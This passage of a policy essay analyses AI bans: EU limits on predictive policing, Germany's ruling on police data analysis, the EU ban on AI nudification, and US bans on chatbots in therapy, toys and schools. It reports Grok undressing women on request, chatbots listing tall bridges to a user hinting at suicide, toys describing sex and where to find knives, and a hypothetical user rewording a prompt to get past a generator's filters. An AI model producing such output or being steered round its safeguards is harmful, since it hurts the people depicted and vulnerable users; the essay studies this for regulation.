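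According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, for example, police may not use AI to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A system that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is also likely to be illegal.

Much depends on the word "solely", which also weakened the GDPR's right to a human decision. The ban doesn't apply if the system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Other information can also take a system outside the ban, although the Commission says it must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police can't evade the rule by adding a token fact. These are the main uses it considers legal:

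| Use | Why the ban does not apply |
|---|---|
| Combining place forecasts with number-plate data on two people suspected of planning a robbery | Police already have evidence, such as their attempts to buy weapons |
| Helping a judge decide whether to detain an accused person before trial, using age, income and employment among other data | There is already an accusation, and the judge makes the assessment |
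| Helping to decide whether to release a prisoner early | The assessment rests on past offences and behaviour in prison |
| Forecasting which areas will have burglaries | The system does not assess individuals |
| Predicting minor traffic offences | These are usually administrative offences, not crimes |
| A business checking customers to protect its own finances | It is not trying to predict a specific crime |

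In the second use, the exception allows income and employment to affect whether the accused waits for his trial in prison, though neither is evidence of whether he committed the crime. The judge must also consider verifiable facts, and the system is subject to the Act's high-risk rules. But a judge who mostly follows the score could still jail someone partly because he is unemployed.

A European version of Chicago's list would be a difficult case. Arrests are verifiable, so police could argue that the list wasn't based solely on profiling. But an old arrest for carrying a gun isn't directly linked to a shooting that hasn't happened, and the Commission's example of children judged by their friends suggests the Commission would be suspicious of such a list. Police would have a stronger argument for listing people recently convicted of violence. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the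 provision doesn't ban crime forecasting entirely.

The line between predictions about places and predictions about people is also not always clear. The Commission treats a system as person-based if it raises a man's score because he lives in an area where it has forecast a lot of crime. But the ban doesn't apply if an officer makes the same judgment himself after looking at a map, because no AI system has assessed the man.

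### Strict conditions instead of a ban

Germany's highest court took a different approach two years before the EU's ban took effect. The states of Hesse and Hamburg had allowed their police to link separate databases and search them for connections between people. Hesse's police used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil-rights group behind the complaint, warned that people who had only witnessed an accident could come under suspicion because their names were in a police file.

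In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Hesse and Hamburg laws were unconstitutional (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). It accepted that preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim, that automated analysis helped achieve it and that no less intrusive method worked as well. The laws failed the last step of the proportionality test because they set almost no limits on the data or methods, and let police use the analysis before there was a sufficiently specific danger. Their wording would even have allowed self-learning systems to predict how dangerous particular people were. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, although the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

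The court allowed data analysis under conditions that become stricter as the analysis becomes more intrusive. Intrusiveness depends on how much the police can learn, how likely errors and discrimination are, and how hard it is to retrace how the software reached its results. The most intrusive analysis requires an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty. Facts must point to a particular danger, and a general expectation of crime is not enough. Weaker conditions may be enough where a law limits the data and methods so that the software only finds more quickly what officers could have found themselves, or where a tool only identifies dangerous places and produces no information about individuals.

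While Hesse rewrote its law, its police could keep using the platform only if specific facts suggested that someone had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. They also had to give their reasons in writing each time. Hamburg's provision became void immediately, although its police had never used it.

| | Place-based forecasts | Person-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|
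| Santa Cruz | Banned unless the council approves | Banned unless the council approves |
| EU AI Act | Outside the ban | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| German court | Allowed under lighter conditions | The most intrusive analysis needs an identifiable danger to life, liberty or similar interests |

The German approach deals better with the objection to treating people as suspects than the AI Act does. Police can escape the Act's ban by adding enough other information to a profile, whereas the German ruling requires evidence of a danger before they run an intrusive search, even if a human is in charge of the results. But somebody has to check the written reasons for these searches, and with thousands a year, a court can examine very few. The conditions also haven't stopped Palantir's software from spreading, and police in several German states now use it. A legislature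 could combine the two approaches by banning scores for people with no factual link to a crime and setting German-style conditions for the rest.

### Britain and the United States in 2026

Britain has no ban on predictive policing, and its government is expanding police AI. In January 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million for PoliceAI, a national programme covering all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. The government hopes the programme will free up the equivalent of 3,000 officers, IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reports. Much of the time saved would come from automating paperwork, which a ban on predictive policing would not affect.

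British campaigners disagree about how far a ban should go. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent testing before police use any system, continuous monitoring, and a ban only on systems found unsafe or discriminatory. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that Amnesty International wants to ban risk profiling altogether. Liberty's plan would remove biased tools but could still let police use an accurate list of predicted offenders, so it doesn't fully answer the objection to acting on forecasts about individuals.

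Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* campaign also asks people to write to their local councillors calling for a ban. This copies the American strategy, but English councils don't run the police as American cities do. A council could refuse to share its housing or school data with a forecasting system, but it couldn't stop the local force from using one, so an effective ban would have to come from Parliament.

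American city bans are similarly limited because they don't bind federal agencies. Laperruque's *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026) reports that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search number-plate camera records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags the cars for officers to stop. In September 2025 an officer who said he was from the FBI pulled over a woman on a road trip through several states and told her the system had flagged her route. Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has also been using bank records to choose which drivers to stop.

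Under the EU's ban, police could argue that the woman's route is actual behaviour rather than a personality trait, and that the officer who stopped her made the human assessment. If a court agreed, the ban wouldn't protect her. The German conditions probably would, because nobody had facts pointing to a danger before the software analysed her journeys.

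## The EU ban on AI-made sexual images and general-purpose systems

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic picture of them naked. Ten leading nudification websites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). Many of these sites can also turn the photograph into an explicit video.

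Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women in Parliament. But the sites were showing manipulated sexual images of only eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudification app next to the politician's portrait or biography.

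General-purpose software can also make these images. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress women in photographs when asked. The European Commission, the British regulators Ofcom and the ICO, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission each opened a formal investigation into AI-made sexual images of this kind, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). A ban on nudification apps would not have covered Grok, which most people use for other things, so legislators needed a rule that would prohibit this use without restricting the others.

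### How the ban got into the AI Act

Spain proposed adding such a ban to the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act that was already under negotiation. The governments' replies from February are in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Spain cited Grok and called its proposal a "red line". Its draft covered any system that made realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if this was likely to cause them significant harm. France's narrower draft covered only systems "designed to" make such material.

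Neither draft suited general-purpose systems. The French draft would probably not have covered Grok, because its developer had not designed it for nudification. The Spanish draft did not take providers' safeguards into account, so a company with excellent filters might have broken the law because one determined user got past them.

Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Belgium supported the aim as long as the ban didn't delay the rest of the package. Finland objected that new prohibitions would make the law less predictable and push its adoption closer to August 2026, when companies needed to know which duties applied to them. Irish member Michael McNamara led the push for the ban in the European Parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

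Finland was right about the timing, as the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties it postponed were due to apply. But the new bans were probably not the main reason it came so late, since EDRi describes industrial machinery as the main dispute in the final negotiations.

### What the two prohibitions cover

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibitions to Article 5. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent and even if the material is wholly synthetic. National law can still permit some activities, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system complies.

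The other covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Each part of this definition leaves something out:

- **Material.** Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini is outside the ban, however humiliating she finds it. Many of the requests to Grok were for pictures like that.
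- **Realism.** The person has to look or sound believable, but the scene doesn't. A lifelike picture of a naked politician on the moon counts, and a cartoon of him does not. The body need not match his real one, which is important because a nudification app has to invent what is under the clothes.
- **Identifiability.** The ban doesn't protect people who don't exist, so software may generate nude pictures of fictitious adults.
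- **Consent.** The person must explicitly agree to the making of this particular material. A woman who once posed for a nude photograph has not agreed to an AI-generated one.
- **Manipulation.** Someone may brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, but may not use AI to expose more of the body or change the sexual act.

The ban applies even if nobody publishes the picture. A regulator doesn't have to show that the picture caused significant harm; the legislators dropped that requirement from Spain's draft.

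### Providers and deployers

Providers can violate the European Parliament and Council's ban in two ways. The simpler is to market a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material.

The other applies to systems built for something else. The forbidden output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification, so a single result that nobody can repeat is not enough. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

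The recitals list possible safeguards, including removing unsuitable pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. The article itself is slightly stricter, requiring safeguards to "reliably prevent" that output. If people make a million attempts and a filter stops 99.9% of them, 1,000 pictures still get through. The provider has made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but a court could still doubt that it has reliably prevented the forbidden output.

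Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that designs posters using an image generator with weak safeguards does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces an illegal picture.

### Three cases

Some websites advertise that they can undress people in photographs. Because that is their intended purpose, their only real defence is consent. The legislators expect such a system to have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. The leading sites mainly ask the user to tick a box confirming that the person consented, which does not prove that they did.

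Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a lifelike AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test can't prove that the sites would do the same with a real person's photo, so Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or test them with real photos donated by volunteers. Donated photos would work well because the volunteers would know whether the site had asked for their consent.

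The law is clear in this case but hard to enforce. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, and the tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but some countries were not ready to enforce it. Austria, for example, had not named an enforcement authority, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026).

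Fines may not deter small operators either. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small companies face the lower of the Act's two limits on fines, so a site with sales of 2 million euros a year would risk at most 7% of that, or 140,000 euros. Cutting the sites off from their customers may be more effective. The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they do to stop these apps spreading through their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

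In the second case, a man asks a popular image generator to undress his former girlfriend. The filters block the request, but he finds a roundabout wording that gets past them. The provider didn't intend this, but it could foresee that people would try. Once he posts the wording online, anyone can reproduce the result without modifying the software.

Whether the provider has broken the law then depends on its safeguards. The provider has probably complied if they matched the state of the art and it blocks the new wording once someone reports it. If it ignores reports for months, its system becomes prohibited even though the software hasn't changed. This largely meets EDRi's demand that providers not be liable merely because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system (trick it into ignoring its restrictions).

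In the third case, a developer releases an open-weight image model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The model has no safeguards and will produce nude pictures of real people on request. The developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use. For this reason, the corrections that the legislators expect after a release depend on how the provider distributes the system. But the developer could have removed nude pictures from the training data before release, which would have protected every copy. Because it took no precautions, it is likely to break the ban if it offers the model as a usable system.

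The developer might still avoid responsibility because the law is uncertain on two points. Article 5 prohibits AI systems, and the AI Act treats a bare model as a component of a system, so the responsible provider may be whoever adds an interface to it. The developer also isn't responsible if producing the forbidden output requires significant technical modification. Retraining a model on pornography probably qualifies, while deleting one line of code to switch off a filter probably doesn't, and many modifications fall between the two. Shultz and colleagues want EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models. This matters in practice because at least two of the sites Mantzarlis tested send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The operators of those sites are responsible for what they offer, whichever model they use.

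The two earlier drafts would have treated these providers differently:

| Provider | French draft | Spanish draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification site | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| General image generator with strong filters | Allowed | Possibly banned once a user defeats the filters | Allowed while its safeguards are adequate |
| Open-weight system without safeguards | Allowed unless designed for this purpose | Probably banned | Banned if it makes such images without significant modification |

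### A duty to mitigate, with the penalties of a ban

The rule is a ban in the strict sense for a nudification site that doesn't obtain consent, since no filter would make its business legal, but for general-purpose systems it is a duty to mitigate. Unlike the Act's ordinary duties, this one took effect without waiting for technical standards, and a provider who fails it faces the higher fines for prohibited practices.

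Because the duty is tied to the state of the art, it can become stricter without a new law. If a better filter becomes widely available in 2028, a provider that still uses its 2026 filter may no longer comply. Providers also can't excuse poor filters on the grounds that the whole industry has them, because the safeguards must demonstrably work.

This part of the ban is a standard in Kaplow's terms, with the drawback that a provider learns exactly what it required only when a regulator or court assesses the provider's safeguards. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the prohibitions took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before they have final guidance. Finland's concern about predictability therefore looks reasonable for general-purpose systems, though not for nudification sites, whose operators know what they are selling.

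The EU also enforces the rule in a way that fits a duty to mitigate. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms. It can end a case by accepting a provider's promise to improve its safeguards and making that promise binding. That makes sense for an image generator with weak filters, but the Office would have little to negotiate with a company whose whole product is illegal.

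This technique suits harms where blocking most attempts prevents most of the damage, which may not be true of help with building weapons. It also works only if filters can separate the forbidden use from lawful ones. Image software can recognise nudity fairly well, but it can't detect whether the person shown consented, so the safest policy for the provider of a general-purpose system is to refuse all realistic nude images of real people.

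### Is the ban proportionate?

The European Union's legislators accepted in recital 14 that the prohibitions restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They argued that this is justified because the prohibitions protect other people's rights and are "closely tailored". The prohibitions cover only realistic pictures of identifiable people, allow pictures made with consent, and require only reasonable and adequate safeguards from providers of general-purpose systems.

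These limits address much of the objection that the ban is too broad. A cartoonist can still draw a president naked, for example, but the ban has no exception for satire that looks like a photograph. That seems a small loss, since the joke rarely depends on viewers believing the nudity is real.

The recital is weaker on necessity, because it calls the ban proportionate without comparing it with any milder alternative, such as a deadline for platforms to remove the pictures. According to Shultz and colleagues, American and British rules now require removal within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. But even with a deadline, a victim has to find a picture before she can report it, and others may have copied it by then. Labelling pictures as AI-made would help even less, because a nude picture can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake. So the ban is probably necessary,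 but the legislators should have made that argument themselves.

They also judged the tailoring by what the law forbids, without considering what providers will block to be safe. A company that risks 7% of its turnover for weak filters, and usually nothing for excessive ones, has a strong incentive to block too much. EDRi fears that filters will even catch information on sexual and reproductive health. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the review of Article 5 that EDRi accuses the legislators of bypassing would have been a good opportunity to examine it.

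### Whether criminal law would have been enough

Another option was to punish the people who make the images instead of restricting the software. They intend the harm, and a use ban enforced through criminal law does not restrict anyone else. Slovenia supported Spain's aim but warned against duplicating EU laws that already dealt with the problem.

France replied that criminal law mostly applies after the event and can't keep these systems off the market. The number of offenders supports its argument, because a prosecutor would have to find each user separately, often behind an anonymous account, while one provider can stop thousands of attempts by fixing its filters.

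The existing criminal law also has a gap. A 2024 EU directive requires countries to criminalise making and then publishing a sexual deepfake of someone if serious harm is likely, but it doesn't require them to punish someone who makes one and keeps it private. Countries have until June 2027 to comply.

The AI Act doesn't cover him either, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The man who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of his former girlfriend therefore breaks neither law, unless his country has gone further than the directive. Her main protection under EU law is then the provider's duty to prevent the software from making such images.

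## Bans on chatbots in therapy, toys and schools

The EU banned a particular kind of output, AI-made sexual images, while several American states and cities have banned AI from whole settings. Illinois bars it from conversations between therapists and patients, New York and California have banned chatbot toys, and New York City has barred its younger pupils from using generative AI (software that produces text, pictures or speech).

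| | Who is bound | What remains allowed | How long it lasts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Anyone who offers therapy to the public, including licensed therapists | Paperwork, notes and draft treatment plans that a therapist approves | No end date | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York toy ban | Makers, distributors and sellers | Toys for children over 12; chatbots that are not in toys | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 | Up to $15,000 a day per violation |
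| California toy ban | Makers and sellers | Products for people of 16 and over; some smart speakers and video-game characters | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | Lawsuits for injunctions, damages and legal fees |
| New York City schools | The city's own schools | Assistive technology; small trials in high schools | The 2026–27 school year | No fines, because it is an internal policy |

A ban on chatbots in a particular setting is simple to state, and a shopkeeper can follow "no chatbots in toys" without measuring any harm. But the same chatbot is usually available outside that setting.

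### Illinois reserves therapy for people

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which the governor signed in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI to schedule appointments, write up notes and look for trends in anonymised data, but patients whose sessions are recorded or transcribed must first agree in writing to such uses. The professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with patients. These limits apply even if the patient consents, so this is a ban in the strict sense.

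The law's supporters wanted to protect patients from unqualified products and to protect therapists' jobs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). These aims can conflict, because a chatbot that treated people well would threaten more jobs. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez, a state representative, compared chatbots to someone who pretends to have medical training. Her comparison is a good argument against a chatbot that poses as a therapist, but a much weaker one against a therapist who openly gives a patient a tested chatbot to use between sessions, which the law also forbids. Weizenbaum's objection to machine therapists would cover both cases, but the legislators mostly argued from competence, which can be tested.

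Other states have passed less restrictive laws. Nevada's 2025 law forbids companies to present their AI as able to provide professional mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah permits mental health chatbots, but their providers must tell users that they are talking to AI and may not sell what users reveal about their health.

### What the therapy trials found

The best-known evidence in favour of AI therapy comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapy conversations written by experts. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average and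 symptoms of anxiety by 31%, considerably more than among people on the waiting list. Users spent about six hours with the chatbot and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial therefore supports a supervised chatbot, and a company that sold Therabot without staff might get worse results. Comparison with a waiting list also makes almost any treatment look good, because people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere. It is still a reasonable comparison for people who have no therapist, but for those who do, the right comparison would be ordinary therapy, which the trial did not test.

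General chatbots have done worse in tests of dangerous situations. In a 2025 study led from Stanford, Jared Moore and colleagues sent language models messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts or other symptoms. In one, the user had just lost their job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some models expressed sympathy and then listed bridges. The models responded appropriately about 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists who saw the same messages. Researchers at RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. The chatbots handled the least and most dangerous questions fairly well but were inconsistent on those in between. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the error rates are out of date. The tests also measured only single replies, so they don't show whether people who confide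 in a chatbot for months end up better or worse off.

Many people have no therapist as an alternative to a chatbot. Only about half of American adults with a mental illness received any treatment in 2024, according to an annual federal survey, and more than 120 million Americans live in areas the government considers short of mental health workers. Jacobson has estimated that there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The Illinois law does nothing to increase the number of therapists. It has no exception for research, which would make a trial like Therabot's legally risky in Illinois, and no procedure for approving a chatbot that proves safe.

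### Comfort that nobody sells as therapy

Illinois bars licensed professionals from letting AI conduct "therapeutic communication", which includes emotional support only in "a clinical or professional setting". Suppose a woman in Chicago loses her job and tells a chatbot that she feels worthless, and it offers sympathy and suggests a breathing exercise. If her therapist gave her the chatbot for this purpose, the therapist would break the law. The rule does not apply if she turns to ChatGPT on her own.

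A regulator could try to apply the law's broader rule against offering therapy without a licensed professional. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and the chatbot might well improve hers. But its maker sells it as a general assistant, and the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The more natural reading is that neither she nor the company has broken the law.

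This use is common. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21 and reported in late 2025 that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93% found the advice helpful, though the survey did not measure whether it had helped. Illinois has therefore banned supervised AI therapy and probably left the unsupervised kind legal. A company can also rename its "AI therapist" a "companion" and change little else. Removing the label still has some value, since people may trust a product more, and look less hard for other help, if its name suggests it is qualified.

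A law can avoid this problem by regulating what a chatbot does, whatever its maker calls it. California passed such a law in September 2026 and named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October, New York required companies to block "harmful features" for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

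These laws cover the general chatbots that the Illinois ban seems to miss, but they have to define the features, and those definitions can be too broad. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, opposed a bill on unsafe chatbot features in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, warning that the bill's definitions would also cover educational and general-purpose tools. These laws also protect only minors, so a similar law in Illinois wouldn't help the woman in Chicago.

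### What testers found in the toys

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four chatbot toys in 2025, all marketed for children between 3 and 12. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that held long conversations about sex and told testers where to find knives and matches. Its maker suspended sales for a time. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But a stuffed panda listed ten places to look for knives, and a plastic bunny for children as young as three gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had promised a review. The filters in both the panda and the bunny became less reliable as the conversation went on.

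In January 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children (reported in Carley 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). It advised parents to avoid the toys for children under five and to use "extreme caution" from 6 to 13 (reported in Klein 2026, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*). PIRG found two toys that listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, one of which also took photographs in a mode that was supposed to prevent it.

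These tests were small, and the adults who ran them were looking for failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often a child would encounter one. They show that the products on sale in 2026 had serious faults and that a maker could fix at least some of them. On this evidence alone, the natural response would be a conditional ban, keeping each toy off the market until it passes an independent test.

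### A ban aimed at companionship

New York State Senate's *S. 9408-A* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 24 November, goes further and bans the toys whatever tests they pass. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports Hochul's explanation that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and talking explicitly to children. The ban covers children's toys that contain an "AI companion", a term borrowed from an earlier New York law, and doesn't mention the behaviour Hochul described. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.

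The word "and" joins these three features, so a toy apparently needs all of them to fall under the ban. A toy that forgot each conversation and never asked how a child felt could therefore be legal in New York even if it listed the knives in the kitchen, while a toy with good content filters would be illegal if it remembered the child's name and worries.

This makes sense only if companionship is itself the danger. Andrew Gounardes, the senator who proposed the ban, made that argument in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026). He warned that toys designed to create attachment could replace the human company in which children learn empathy, and that children under five can't tell AI from a person. Filters wouldn't address that objection, and might make the toy a more convincing friend. But the evidence is thin. Gounardes cites a study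 of how the toys are designed and a finding that almost two-thirds of parents worry about children spending less time with friends and family, which measures parents' expectations, not what happened to their children. PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, said we won't know all the long-term effects until the first children raised with AI companions grow up.

New York takes its definition of a toy from federal law, which covers products intended for play by children aged 12 or younger. Sellers may try to avoid the definition by stating a higher age. Campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, and many listings advertised a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. This shouldn't exempt the toys, because the federal definition depends partly on how a seller promotes the product.

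A gap in enforcement may matter more. The law forbids anyone to make or sell the toys, but the attorney general can sue only an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. A toyshop could argue that it isn't an operator because it only sells the toys. The original bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9408* (2026), let the attorney general sue any violator. Under both versions, the attorney general doesn't have to prove that a toy injured anyone.

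California's ban covers toys for children under 16, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). It too defines the forbidden chatbot by its ability to meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship. People can sue for injunctions, damages and legal fees, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), so enforcement doesn't depend on the attorney general.

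### Expiry dates without studies

Gounardes presented his ban as a pause "so experts can study the impact on kids". The original bill required four state officials to report within four years on the toys' educational value, their effects on attachment and development, and whether parents use the controls. That would have given legislators about a year to read the findings before the ban expired. The version Hochul signed drops the study but keeps the expiry date, so legislators may know little more when the ban ends in February 2032 than they do now.

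California has a similar problem. The State Senate described its bill as a way to allow time for safety regulations, but the law doesn't require anyone to write them.

More than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay in November 2026 to keep the toys off sale until independent tests show that they are safe. This restriction would end only when there is evidence of safety, whereas both state bans end on a fixed date regardless of the evidence. The approach would work well for explicit talk and talk about knives, which a laboratory can test in a week, but badly for attachment, because showing that a toy is safe for a child's development requires letting some children play with it for a long time. A state that bans sales could still fund a study of volunteers whose parents agree, or follow children elsewhere who already own the toys.

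### Schools in New York City and Norway

Norway banned generative AI in its primary schools in June 2026, and New York City followed in September with a one-year moratorium, according to Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*. The city's policy bans AI that pupils from pre-school to eighth grade (about age 14) use directly, which affects around 600,000 children. It also bans companion chatbots in every grade. Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in five trials of AI. The city still allows assistive technology for disabled pupils and those learning English, as Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, but teachers may not use AI for grading.

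Mayor Zohran Mamdani rejected the technology industry's view that AI in early education is inevitable and necessary. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) attributes the policy to pressure from organised parents. Experiments partly support the parents' worry, although the results depend heavily on how pupils use the software.

In the best-known experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics in one of three ways: with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. During practice, students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those with books and notes, and students with the hint version solved 127% more. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had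 used books and notes, apparently because the chatbot had done the work for them. The hints prevented most of that harm, but students who had received them did only about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

Other trials have found gains. At Harvard, 194 physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers found that secondary pupils who attended a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than pupils who did not. Some of that gain must come from the extra lessons. In an American trial involving 1,800 schoolchildren, human tutors received AI suggestions on what to say next, and their pupils were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. A ban limited to AI that pupils use directly would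 still allow this kind of tool.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the three in which learners used AI themselves involved teenagers or adults. They offer little guidance on whether a seven-year-old learns to read better or worse with a chatbot, and evidence is missing for the ages New York's policy covers.

The city will at least review its moratorium. A coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts will assess it and the trials and publish recommendations, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*. But all the trials are in high schools, and the younger pupils all stopped using AI at the same time, so the city has no group to compare them with. If it had let a few randomly chosen primary schools keep a well-designed tutor, the coalition could have learned much more. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s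 new school AI ban explained* (2026) found that days before term began, schools still didn't know which tools the ban covered.

Pupils can still use a chatbot for homework, where they are probably most tempted to let it do the work. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. As Stan points out, it regulates software that grades pupils but not software that does their homework.

### A flat rule for children and what it costs

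Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay said of AI toys that it is "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here", as quoted in OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Unlike an adult, who can ignore a chatbot's answer or complain about it, a four-year-old may not know that anything is wrong. Her parents can't easily check, because the filters in some toys fail only after a long conversation. An outright ban protects her without relying on her judgement, her parents' patience or a regulator's ability to test every software update.

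The Reason Foundation, which favours free markets, opposes the ban in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It objects that the bill treats a toy with good filters and parental controls exactly like one with none, so makers have no reason to compete on safety. It also argues that children would lose products that might help them learn, and that legislators will face the same decision when the ban expires. According to The National (2025), PIRG itself accepts that chatbots could offer children personal support in learning.

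The foundation is right that a ban covering even safe products gives makers less incentive to improve safety than a test they can pass. But makers can still compete on safety for customers outside the two states, where roughly five out of six Americans live. Retailers can also apply pressure without a law. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had criticised, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026).

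How much people lose from a ban depends mostly on what they can use instead. Children can play with ordinary toys, and nobody has shown that they miss much without talking ones, so a flat ban is easy to defend for toys even though the evidence of lasting harm is weak. A pupil who loses an AI tutor for a year still has a teacher, and the city can restore the software next September. An adult in Illinois who can't find a therapist may have nothing except a general chatbot. People probably lose the most there, and Illinois is the only one of these places whose ban has no end date.

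### The threat of federal pre-emption

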